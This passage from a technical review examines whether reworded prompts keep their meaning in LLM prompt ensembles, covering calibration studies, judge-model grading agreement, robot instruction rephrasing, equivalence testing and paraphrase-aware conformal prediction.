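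Similarity weights may not catch small changes in meaning. In the paper's leading example, GPT-3 wrongly answers "No" when asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Two of the four rephrasings ask whether this is "likely" or "possible". The answer to each version is yes because Jay-Z is much older, but if the two were close in age, it would be clear that this was possible but not whether it would happen. The sentences share most of their words, so the change would probably lower their similarity score very little.

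The method did less well in a later test with Llama 3.1 8B. *Functional-level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-tuning on LLMs* (2024) reports that its ECE was 0.07 to 0.15 on four tasks. On each task, the paper's own method, which requires training, had a lower ECE. The comparison has no single-prompt baseline, so it does not show whether the rephrasings helped.

### Ambiguous questions

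Cox and colleagues report no check that their rephrasings kept the meaning. This matters most for ambiguous questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could be answered "anagram" or "dyslexia". As in the *Jungle Book* example, each rephrasing might have a different meaning, so a model that knows both answers would vary between wordings. If the dataset lists only one answer as correct, the grader would also mark some of the model's answers wrong. The variance would then predict errors that don't come from a lack of knowledge.

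*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions with ambiguity labels, and found that they generally did better on the unambiguous questions, with or without retrieved documents. Hou and colleagues tried to identify the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA from the variation in a model's answers. Repeatedly sampling answers to the original wording gave an AUROC of 54.9 percent, close to chance, while measuring disagreement between answers to different clarifications written by GPT-4 gave 71.7 percent. If ordinary rephrasings sometimes act as clarifications, disagreement between the answers to them would also reveal some of this ambiguity.

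The results in *Mapping from Meaning* do not clearly fit this explanation. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that more than half of natural queries are ambiguous, compared with only about 16 percent of TriviaQA questions. If ambiguity caused most of the gain, the gain should be larger on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. It was slightly larger for Llama 2 Chat but smaller for GPT-3.5. The comparison is rough because Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found that uncertainty scores predict errors less well on ambiguous questions, which could reduce the gain on Natural Questions.

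The base model's results are also hard to interpret. Rephrasings that ask different questions should change its answers too, yet rephrasing hardly improved its AUROC. This may be because a base model already gives several of the possible answers when sampled with a single wording. Repeating the experiment on only the unambiguous questions in AmbigQA would show how much of the gain remains.

### Rewording as noise

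Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, explain the benefit without relying on meaning. In their main experiments, the model always gives its most probable answer, so repeating a question gives the same answer. They ask ten rephrased versions of a multiple-choice question and measure confidence as the share of versions that get the most common answer.

For a choice between answers A and B, let *u* be the model's internal margin in favour of A, averaged over rephrasings. The model's probability for A at this margin is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). Each rephrasing shifts the margin by a random amount, and the model picks A whenever the result is above zero. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) with scale *s*, then

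share of rephrasings answered A = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/s))

When *s* is 1, the share equals the model's hidden probability. With a margin of 1.1, for instance, A gets 75 percent of the answers when *s* is 1 and 63 percent when *s* is 2. Stronger noise therefore makes the model less confident in the same way as temperature scaling, and the derivation does not require the noise to preserve meaning. The researchers found that the shifts for Mistral 7B on one dataset were approximately logistic.

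They compared four rephrasing rules. "Reword" replaces words with synonyms, "rephrase" also changes the sentence structure, "paraphrase" rebuilds the question, and "expansion" adds detail. These are the results for Mistral 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all the answer options, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Rule | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
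|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, confidence always 100% | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| Reword | 0.619 | 0.120 | 0.512 | 0.846 |
| Rephrase | 0.555 | 0.125 | 0.571 | 0.817 |
| Paraphrase | 0.525 | 0.102 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| Expansion | 0.602 | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.847 |

Across three models and three datasets, the "expansion" and "reword" rules worked best on average. The baseline, constant confidence, is weak because its AUROC is 0.5 by definition. Accuracy also fell by 12 to 22 points in the table, which cancelled most of the benefit on the Brier score. On the easier version of the dataset, all four rules gave Mistral a worse Brier score than complete confidence in the original answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rephrasings may have destroyed the meaning of the question.

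Their examples support this suspicion. The original question was which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the correct answer is saliva in the mouth. "Reword" changed "digestive system" to "gastrointestinal tract", which some people use only for the stomach and intestines. Mistral's "paraphrase" contained two questions. An "expansion" by Llama 2 13B was about which part has the "most significant logic-based influence on the breakdown of food". This is a question of importance instead of order, and the stomach or the small intestine would be a reasonable answer. Mistral's "rephrase" kept the meaning best, although that rule had the lowest AUROC of the four in the table. These examples are too few to establish how often each rule changes the meaning, but they give no sign that the most faithful rule works best.

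Repeating the original question and varying the answers through random word choice sometimes worked better than rephrasing the question. When Llama 2 13B chose its words at random from the 40 most probable, its Brier score on all three datasets was lower (better) than with any form of rephrasing. For Mistral, random word choice produced little variation, and rephrasing improved AUROC much more.

Noise could explain part of the gain in *Mapping from Meaning* too, even though uniform noise does not change which question has the larger margin. If two questions have margins of 4 and 8, a model sampled 12 times would give constant answers to both about 80 percent of the time, so their variances would usually tie at zero. With four times as much noise, both sets of answers would be constant less than 1 percent of the time, and answers to the question with the smaller margin would usually vary more.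 This would help a chat model with a narrow range of answers more than a base model, which matches the pattern Cox and colleagues found.

Their own comparison of rephrasing with temperature is evidence against the noise explanation. Raising GPT-3.5's sampling temperature improved AUROC but lowered accuracy, while rephrasing improved AUROC without that loss. However, their single-wording baseline was a randomly chosen rephrasing, so its accuracy already reflected any loss from moving away from the original question. A comparison with the original wording would show whether rephrasing lowers accuracy.

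### Twenty wordings for a robot

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied prompt ensembles to robots in simulation. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, and outputs movements as tokens. Before the robot moved, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and used the result as the confidence that the robot would complete the task. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction. The robot always acted on the original instruction. The researchers used the rephrasings only to compute 20 more confidence figures, which they averaged.

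The main tests used three sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 500 trials in each. The last column shows the Brier score of a constant prediction equal to the robot's actual success rate on those tasks.

| Model and tasks | ECE, original wording | ECE, 20 rephrasings | Brier, 20 rephrasings | Brier, constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
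| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Expected calibration error fell by 24 to 40 percent for OpenVLA but hardly changed for UniVLA and MolmoAct. In five of the six cases, the constant prediction would have had a better Brier score than the ensemble, so the ensemble's probabilities were of limited use for predicting which trials would fail.

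OpenVLA's calibration also improved with two other rephrasing prompts. Both required every instruction to begin with "pick" and include "place", and one also asked for the smallest possible changes. All three prompts reduced ECE and NLL on all three sets of tasks. Calibration error also generally fell as the ensemble grew from one rephrasing to five, ten and twenty. Average confidence should be about the same at every size, so this trend suggests that averaging removed random variation between wordings, in addition to any general reduction in confidence.

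Zollo and Zemel average the model's confidence in whichever movement it prefers under each wording, so disagreement between wordings about which way to move does not directly affect the result. Suppose the robot can move left or right, and one wording makes the model 90 percent sure of left while another makes it 90 percent sure of right. Their method gives an average confidence of 90 percent, whereas an ordinary prompt ensemble would average the probabilities of each movement and give both 50 percent.

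OpenVLA's first movement often changed when the instruction was rephrased. It matched the original movement in all six motion coordinates in 13 percent of cases on Spatial, 43 percent on Object and 10 percent on Goal. The average difference in motion was only 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the decision to open or close the gripper matched more than 99 percent of the time. Comparing first movements cannot establish whether two instructions are equivalent. A robot can reach the same bowl by many paths, so its first movement may differ even if the instructions mean the same thing. Matching movements are also inconclusive, because *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that models of this kind tend to ignore the instruction completely, and such a model would respond to every wording alike.

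### When the robot acts on the rephrasing

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested the reworded instructions on simulated robots. The model π0.5 succeeded every time when told to "fire up the stove", but only 6 percent of the time when told to "turn on the stove". Replacing "plate" with "dish" reduced its success by 56 percentage points. The effect of rewording varies between models. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on paraphrased instructions ranged from 51 to 82 percent.

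Watts and Cui also found that equivalence can depend on the scene. "Bottle" may safely replace a more specific name when there is one bottle on the table, but it is ambiguous when there are two. They found 23 sets of wordings for π0.5 with statistically significant differences in success, then removed eight because the less successful wording might have matched more than one object. In Zollo and Zemel's experiment, GPT-4o-mini rephrased the instruction without an image, so it could not check for this ambiguity.

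Large differences in success between wordings would also undermine the averaging itself. Suppose a model reported a confidence of 1.00 for "fire up the stove" and 0.06 for "turn on the stove", matching the robot's success rate for each. The average would be 0.53, even though the robot would always succeed with the first instruction. Averaging can improve calibration only if the differences in confidence between wordings are mostly noise. If they reflect how well the robot carries out each wording, the confidence for the original instruction is a better estimate than the average, even when all the instructions mean the same thing.

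## Checking rephrasings with people, embeddings and judge models

Most of the ensembles described so far relied on an instruction to keep the meaning, with no check afterwards. Researchers who do check usually compute a similarity score with an embedding model, ask a judge model, or ask people. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) used all three. Its rephrasings scored well on every check, but language models often responded to them differently.

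### Five wordings of a grading prompt

The prompts in this study tell a judge model how to grade a text, for example whether a chatbot's reply is understandable, or how well the evidence supports an answer. For each grading task, the researchers took an existing prompt and had Claude 3 Opus write four rephrasings. They then compared the prompts for each task in pairs:

| Check | Average result |
|---|---|
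| Embedding similarity (Sentence-BERT) | 0.93 |
| Similarity according to three judge models | 79, 81 and 84 percent |
| People's rating of whether both prompts require the same evaluation task | 76 out of 100 |

The prompts were not near-copies, since their word overlap averaged only 0.38.

Five models then graded the same texts under the different wordings. The temperature was close to zero, so chance had almost no influence on the grades. The researchers measured agreement between the grades across wordings with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters (1 is again perfect agreement).

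| What the model graded | Scale | Average kappa | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether evidence supports an answer | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20, 0.85 |
| Whether an answer conveys the same information as a reference | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23, 0.54 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15, 0.55 |
| Whether a reply is specific to the conversation | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23, 0.55 |
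| Whether a reply is understandable | Yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15, 0.60 |
| Overall quality of an answer | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20, 0.42 |
| Quality of a reply in a dialogue | Yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16, 0.41 |

These figures average 0.40, although the paper's text gives the overall agreement as 0.24. Both figures are far below the 0.89 that the models reached in five runs with an unchanged prompt. Ten people who graded texts with reworded instructions reached an agreement of 0.80.

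The wording can also change which model looks best. When the researchers used a judge model to rank four language models by how correctly they answered reading questions, 43 percent of rank positions changed between wordings. But in one test with the overall-quality prompts, the ranking never changed.

Rankings are more stable when the ranked models differ more. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to rephrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each. The scores of 34 models fell significantly, but their order changed little. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24 to 87 percent, so most were too far apart for a change of a few points to reorder them.

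### How much a difference in meaning could explain

Some of the prompts in *Prompt Lottery* are clearly not equivalent. The judge model's criteria are accuracy and completeness in one overall-quality prompt, and clarity, usefulness and appropriateness in another. An accurate but confusing answer deserves a higher grade under the first prompt than under the second, so even an error-free model would give it different grades, and Equation 7 fails.

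In a subtler case, the question "Is the response understandable?" became whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Subasic and colleagues consider the two questions the same in content and suggest that the longer wording only implies a higher standard. But an ensemble depends on the questions having the same correct answers, and those answers differ if a careful reader would apply the higher standard.

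Such differences probably explain only part of the disagreement. The five prompts for comparing an answer with a reference have nearly the same meaning. They all ask how much of the reference's information the answer conveys, and they describe grades 1 and 5 in almost the same way. Yet agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the overall-quality prompts, which name different criteria. Part of that gap may come from the scales, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as the same level of disagreement as a 1 and a 10, and a ten-point scale leaves more room for near misses.

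The differences between models are better evidence. Under the five correctness prompts, GPT-oss-120B's grades agreed at 0.85 and Qwen3-VL's at 0.20. If the prompts required different grades, a good judge model should have given different grades. GPT-oss-120B may have missed some real differences between the prompts, but more likely, most of the disagreement among Qwen3-VL's grades was due to the model's errors.

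The human figure of 0.80 also suggests that the meaning stayed largely the same, but it may apply to only some of the prompts. The paper's appendix labels one set as the user study prompts, and this set is nearly the same as the prompts for comparing an answer with a reference. If people graded only with these, their agreement is no evidence that the overall-quality prompts also kept their meaning.

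Many of the texts also seem to have been borderline. When the researchers kept the prompt unchanged but raised the temperature to 0.7, agreement between runs fell to 0.39, about as low as with rewording. If one wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, the verdicts at a temperature near zero are opposite even though the probabilities are almost the same. Kappa can therefore overstate how much the wordings differ for an ensemble that averages probabilities, as BayesPE does. A difference in meaning too small for any of the checks to detect could also reverse the verdict on a borderline text.

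Agreement across wordings can help identify reliable grades. On one dataset, grades shared by more than half of the prompts correlated with human grades at 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a simple average. But this method drops every text without a majority grade. When the researchers kept those texts and gave them the average grade, the result was still better than simple averaging on that dataset (0.61), but slightly worse on the other two. Much of the gain therefore came from leaving out difficult texts.

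### What embedding scores miss

Prompts for the same task share a topic and much of their vocabulary, which is enough for a high embedding score. The details that decide the correct answer may take up only a word or two (the examples are invented):

| Detail | One prompt | Another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Answer "yes" if the evidence supports the response. | Answer "yes" if the evidence does not support the response. |
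| Numbers | Give the best responses a 5 and the worst a 1. | Give the best responses a 1 and the worst a 5. |
| Scope | Does the evidence support every claim in the response? | Does the evidence support any claim in the response? |

The problem is worse for long prompts. Sentence-BERT usually averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, so one changed word has less effect among a hundred words than among ten. Subasic and colleagues cite 0.80 as a common threshold for high similarity. The contradictory answers that Hoche and colleagues tested had an average similarity of 0.91 under another embedding model, so they would have passed that threshold easily.

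Some researchers try to prevent such changes when they generate the prompts. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which removes only one source of error.

In *Prompt Lottery*, pairs of prompts with higher embedding similarity did not get more consistent grades (correlation −0.11, not statistically significant). The similarity scores ranged only from 0.92 to 0.95, which is too narrow to show whether similarity matters. But a score of 0.93 does not guarantee agreement, since kappa for these prompts ranged from 0 to 0.7.

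### Judge models with the generator's blind spots

A judge model reads both prompts and can detect a "not" that hardly affects an embedding score. Its main weakness is that it may make the same errors about meaning as the model that wrote the rephrasing. If one model does both jobs and treats "gastrointestinal tract" as an exact synonym for "digestive system", it may write a faulty rephrasing and then approve it.

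Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used GPT-4.1-mini both to rephrase factual and mathematical questions and to check whether the meaning had changed. For the rephrasing, they gave it hints such as changing the sentence structure or the tone. They discarded rephrasings that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original, then those that GPT-4.1-mini judged to differ in meaning or that failed a separate model's test of mutual entailment.

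Thirteen models answered the remaining questions, without random word choice. Their overall accuracy usually changed by less than five points, even though many individual answers changed. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original questions as by majority vote over the wordings, because gains and losses cancelled out. The original answer and the majority answer got different grades on 23 percent of the questions.

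To test whether faulty rephrasings were responsible, the researchers added a second judge model for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average number of rephrasings per question fell from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 as the second judge and to 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini, so the number of acceptable rephrasings depends heavily on the judge. The table shows how often the original answer and the majority answer got different grades.

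| Model answering | GPT-4.1-mini as judge | GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that stricter filtering does not change their findings. That is true of the weaker models in the table, but for the three stronger ones, between 28 and 49 percent of the mismatches disappeared. The numbers are small, at roughly 8 to 13 questions per model, and having fewer rephrasings also affects the majority vote. But the pattern makes sense. A faulty rephrasing can change any model's answer, while a better model makes fewer errors of its own, so faulty rephrasings cause a larger share of its disagreement. Users of better models therefore have to check the prompts more carefully before treating disagreement as model uncertainty.

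Training can make a generator better at getting changes of meaning past a judge model. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to train a small language model to rephrase questions. A rephrasing gets no reward if DeepSeek-V3 judges that the meaning has changed. Otherwise, it gets more reward for differing from the generator's other attempts and, in the second stage of training, for leading another model to a wrong answer. A rephrasing whose change of meaning DeepSeek-V3 misses can get the full reward, because a different question tends to get a different answer.

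The researchers tested the generator on questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. The table shows how often a rephrasing passed the judge and led to a wrong answer on TruthfulQA.

| Model answering | One rephrasing | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V3 approved 87 percent of the generator's rephrasings on this dataset, and people approved 83 percent of a sample. The researchers take the similar rates as support for the judge model, but the model and the people could have approved different rephrasings. If the sample was typical, between 4 and 17 percent of all rephrasings passed the judge model but people would have rejected them. GPT-5's error rate of 6 percent is within that range, so rephrasings that changed the question could account for all its errors, but they cannot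 account for most of Llama's.

The errors might also occur because the rephrasings are harder to understand, not because their meaning changed. The generator's instructions suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which can make a question harder without changing its answer. However, the rephrasings that caused errors were similar in length and sentence complexity to those that did not.

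Yu and colleagues also compared questions using the internal activations of Qwen2.5-3B. When they added the model's answers to the questions, the distance between the original and the rephrasing usually grew if the rephrasing had caused an error, and usually stayed about the same or shrank if it had not. They conclude that similar questions can still get different answers. The error rates are better evidence for this than the distances, because adding a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to the other is bound to make the texts less alike.

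### What people are asked

Human ratings depend on the question that the raters receive:

| Study | Question to the raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subasic and colleagues | Do both prompts require the same evaluation task? | Average rating of 76 out of 100 |
| Faghih and colleagues | Do both questions "ask the exact same thing"? | 92 to 98 percent agreement with the automatic filter |
| Yu and colleagues | Does the rephrasing keep the original intent and factual reference? | Yes for 83 percent |

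Asking whether two prompts set the same task is the most lenient of these questions. Two prompts that name different criteria can still set the same task in a loose sense if both ask for a rating of overall quality. To test Equation 7, one would have to ask raters whether every possible response deserves the same grade under both prompts. Even then, raters would probably think of typical responses and miss the unusual ones for which the grades differ.

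A rating of 76 out of 100, or about 4 on a five-point scale, is also some way from full equivalence. The raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, which Subasic and colleagues interpret as a shared perception that the prompts are equivalent. But kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it is high only if raters give different ratings to different pairs and agree on which pairs deserve the lower ones. Most raters must therefore have seen some pairs as less equivalent than others. Comparing the models' grades on the highest-rated and lowest-rated pairs would show how much those differences affect grading.

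People can also carry out the task under each wording, as they did in Subasic and colleagues' user study. This tests whether the prompts lead to the same answers, without relying on an impression of their meaning. But people also disagree and make mistakes for reasons other than the wording. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier annotation project in which rewording the guidelines reduced agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same.

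### From one rephrasing to a whole ensemble

A check that works well for single rephrasings can still let faulty ones into most ensembles. If each of ten rephrasings keeps the meaning with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all ten do so is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

About two thirds of such ensembles contain at least one prompt with a different meaning. For 90 percent of ensembles to contain no such prompt, each rephrasing would need a probability of about 0.99 of keeping the meaning.

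Assuming that faults are independent is pessimistic, because they may cluster in questions that are hard to rephrase. In the extreme case, every rephrasing of one question in ten would be faulty and no others would be, so 90 percent of the ensembles would be sound.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many sets in Faghih and colleagues' data are faulty. People checked about 1,250 pairs. If the filter had already accepted these rephrasings, as the paper implies, people rejected 2 to 8 percent of those it accepted. The third column assumes eight independent rephrasings per question, and the last shows how often GPT-4.1's answers to a set of wordings did not all get the same grade.

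| Dataset | Human agreement | Expected sets with a faulty rephrasing | Sets with mixed grades, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.4% | 47% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.6% | 36% | 8% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 96.9% | 22% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 98.0% | 15% | 21% |

Faulty rephrasings could account for all the mixed sets in mathematics, but not all of those for factual questions, even if every faulty rephrasing changed the grade. But the grades for factual questions also distinguish wrong answers from refusals, so some of those mixed sets may contain no correct answer.

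Faulty rephrasings also seem to have lowered accuracy on GSM8K. All 13 models averaged 3 to 6 points lower over the wordings than on the original questions, although their original accuracy ranged from 63 to 95 percent. If a rephrasing changes a number in a problem, any model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Wordings that are harder to follow could also lower every model's score, but they would probably affect the strongest models less.

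### Testing for equivalence

None of these checks includes a rule for how much difference is acceptable. A statistical equivalence test requires the researcher to set such a limit, called the margin, in advance. The test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the researcher accepts equivalence only if the data make this implausible. An ordinary significance test instead assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that. If it finds none, the two things may be the same, or the sample may be too small to show a difference.

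For example, suppose a shop will accept two questions about its reviews as equivalent if their correct answers differ for less than 2 percent of reviews. An employee works out both answers for 20 randomly chosen reviews and finds no differences. An ordinary test detects no difference either, but at 95 percent confidence, the true share of reviews with different answers could still be as high as 14 percent. To show that it is below 2 percent, the employee would need 149 reviews with no differences.

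Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, applies a margin to the outputs of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. In each scenario, a model receives evidence about which of three states is true, and the correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. Dixon converts the model's probabilities for certain phrases into an estimate for each state and checks whether the estimate stays within the margin when the presentation changes. Dixon measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two predictions is the same as the disagreement between two equally weighted prompts in BayesPE's bound.

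| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1-mini within the margin | GPT-4o-mini within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rewriting | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | 70.8% | 81.3% |

Moving the evidence did not change the information, so the correct probabilities stayed the same and the larger changes were the models' errors. This margin therefore tests a model's stability. Testing whether two prompts are equivalent requires comparing their correct answers, as in the shop example.

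The percentages come from 24 scenarios with two runs each, so 93.8 percent is 45 of 48 runs. Even the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that stayed within the margin in only 88 percent of scenarios would still pass all 24 about one time in twenty.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) ranks language models with reworded prompts and discards any rewording that produces too many contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A rewording that asks for something else can still produce a ranking without contradictions, so this filter cannot replace the paper's separate requirement that rewordings keep the meaning.

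A model that ignored the evidence would pass every test of stability. Dixon therefore also made changes that should affect the answer. Leaving out evidence made the estimates clearly worse for both models. When Dixon replaced a piece of evidence with a contradictory one, the estimates moved in the right direction in 95.8 percent of runs for GPT-4.1-mini and in every run for GPT-4o-mini.

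## A test on the distribution of rephrasings: paraphrase-aware conformal prediction

The checks described so far compare prompts two at a time. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the full distributions of rephrasings. It requires a rephraser to produce the same rephrasings, with the same probabilities, from a reworded question as from the original. The paper's statistical guarantee depends on this condition when users reword the questions.

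### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers to each question instead of one answer with a confidence score. The user chooses a rate, such as 90 percent, and the sets contain the right answer at least that often. A large set suggests that the model is uncertain.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual procedure. It gives each possible answer a score that is higher when the answer fits worse, such as one minus the model's probability for that answer. It then sorts the scores of the correct answers to a calibration set of *n* questions from lowest to highest, and uses the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the permitted error rate. The prediction set for a new question contains every answer that scores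 no higher than the threshold.

Suppose that the right answers to nine calibration questions score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95 (invented numbers), and that the user wants 80 percent coverage. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. A set then contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.30:

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Set |
|---|---|
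| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | A |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | A and B |

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains informally as the examples being equally likely to appear in any order. So, if there are no ties, the score of the new question's right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. The set contains the right answer if its score is one of the lowest eight, which has a probability of 80 percent.

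This argument does not require a good model. If the scores are random noise, the sets still contain the right answer often enough, but only because they are large. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so coverage can be lower for hard questions and higher for easy ones.

### Combining scores over rephrasings

Xin and colleagues apply the procedure to multiple-choice questions. In their main experiments, the language model Qwen3-8B writes six rephrasings of each question. The model then reads each rephrasing with the answer options, and the researchers record its internal state at the last token. A small neural network, trained on questions with known answers, turns this state into a probability for each option. The researchers use these probabilities because the language model's own are often overconfident.

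Each option now has six scores, one for each rephrasing. The researchers combine them in one of three ways:

- **Mean.** This equals one minus the average probability, so it is the prediction of an equal-weight prompt ensemble in another form.
- **Weighted mean.** Rephrasings whose internal state is closer to that of the question received count for more.
- **Maximum.** An answer enters the set only if its probability is high enough under every rephrasing.

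Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, object that averaging an answer's scores over rephrasings hides whether those scores are stable. An answer that is very probable under a few rephrasings and improbable under the rest can have the same average as one that is moderately probable under all of them. Their score depends on how consistently an answer ranks near the top, so it penalises the unstable answer. This makes sense if the rephrasings are equivalent, but if some of them change the question, the unstable answer may be the right answer to the original.

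### When only the test questions are reworded

Xin and colleagues test three settings. In the normal setting, all questions keep their original wording. In the fully reworded setting, a language model rewords the training, calibration and test questions. In both settings, the calibration and test questions come from the same source, so they are exchangeable.

In the semi-reworded setting, only the test questions are reworded. This could happen if a developer calibrated a system on exam questions and users then asked similar questions in their own words. If the rewording makes the right answers less probable, more of them score above the threshold and coverage falls.

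To restore the guarantee, Xin and colleagues assume distributional closedness. Let T(· | x) be the distribution of the rephrasings that a rephraser T writes for question *x*. The rephraser is closed if

T(· | x′) = T(· | x) for every x′ that T can produce from x

The proof then has four steps:

1. For a calibration question *x*, the method draws six rephrasings from T(· | x) and calculates the score from them.
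2. For a test question, someone first rewords *x* as x′. The method receives only x′ and draws six rephrasings from T(· | x′).
3. By closedness, these six have the same distribution as six rephrasings of *x*.
4. Since the score depends only on the six rephrasings and the answer, it also has the same distribution as it would without the rewording. The calibration and test scores are exchangeable again, and the guarantee holds.

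Step 4 fails for an ordinary score calculated from the wording received. It can also fail for the weighted mean, whose weights depend on that wording, so the weighted score needs a further assumption.

Closedness must hold for each rephrasing separately, not just on average. Suppose that half the rephrasings of "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" name the 1967 film and half the 2016 film, and that further rephrasing never changes the film. Each film is then named half the time, whether the question is rephrased once or twice. But a set of six rephrasings of the original question names both films 97 percent of the time, while six rephrasings of a version that names the 1967 film all name that film, so closedness correctly rules out this rephraser as a source of equivalent questions.

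### Closedness as a definition of equivalence

One could call two questions equivalent if a given rephraser produces the same distribution of rephrasings for both. Unlike approximate paraphrase, this relation is transitive. If the rephraser is closed, meaning that every rephrasing it produces is equivalent to the original question, then repeated rephrasing cannot drift, because each rephrasing of a rephrasing is a new draw from the original question's distribution.

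But closedness does not ensure that rephrasing preserves meaning. A rephraser could ignore the question and return a question drawn at random from a fixed list of 100. Its output has the same distribution for every input, so it is closed, and all questions count as equivalent. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets are useless. If four options are equally likely to be right and the scores contain no information about which one is, sets with 90 percent coverage must contain 3.6 options on average.

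A more realistic rephraser could fail in the same way. Suppose that whenever a prompt describes a patient and then asks "What is the most likely diagnosis?", the rephraser keeps only the question. A second rephrasing removes nothing more, so the rephraser can be closed even though the first rephrasing made the question unanswerable.

Conversely, a rephraser can preserve the meaning without being closed. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had language models rephrase sentences repeatedly, with only the latest version as input. Without random word choice, Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". The meaning never changed, but the two versions had no rephrasings in common.

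Traces of the original style can have a similar effect. Rephrasings of a very formal question might be fairly formal, and rephrasing them again might produce questions that are only slightly formal.

Even a rule against repeating the input prevents a rephraser from being exactly closed. The rephraser can then produce *x′* from *x* but not from *x′* itself, so the distributions of rephrasings for *x* and *x′* differ. Xin and colleagues discard rephrasings identical to the input, so their rephrasers cannot be exactly closed.

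### Comparing samples

Unlike Equation 7, which refers to a model that nobody has, closedness can be tested in practice by generating many rephrasings of *x* and of x′ and comparing the two samples. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test that could be used for this, although it was designed to find out which model a company's API is running. The test detects a difference if texts from different samples need significantly more substitutions to match than texts from the same sample.

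Repeated rephrasing offers another check. If the rephraser is closed, all the versions in a chain are independent draws from one distribution, so the third version should resemble the first as much as it resembles the second. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds. The versions instead fell into two alternating groups, with each new version resembling the one from two rounds earlier. The pattern persisted when the researchers raised the temperature or alternated between models or prompts.

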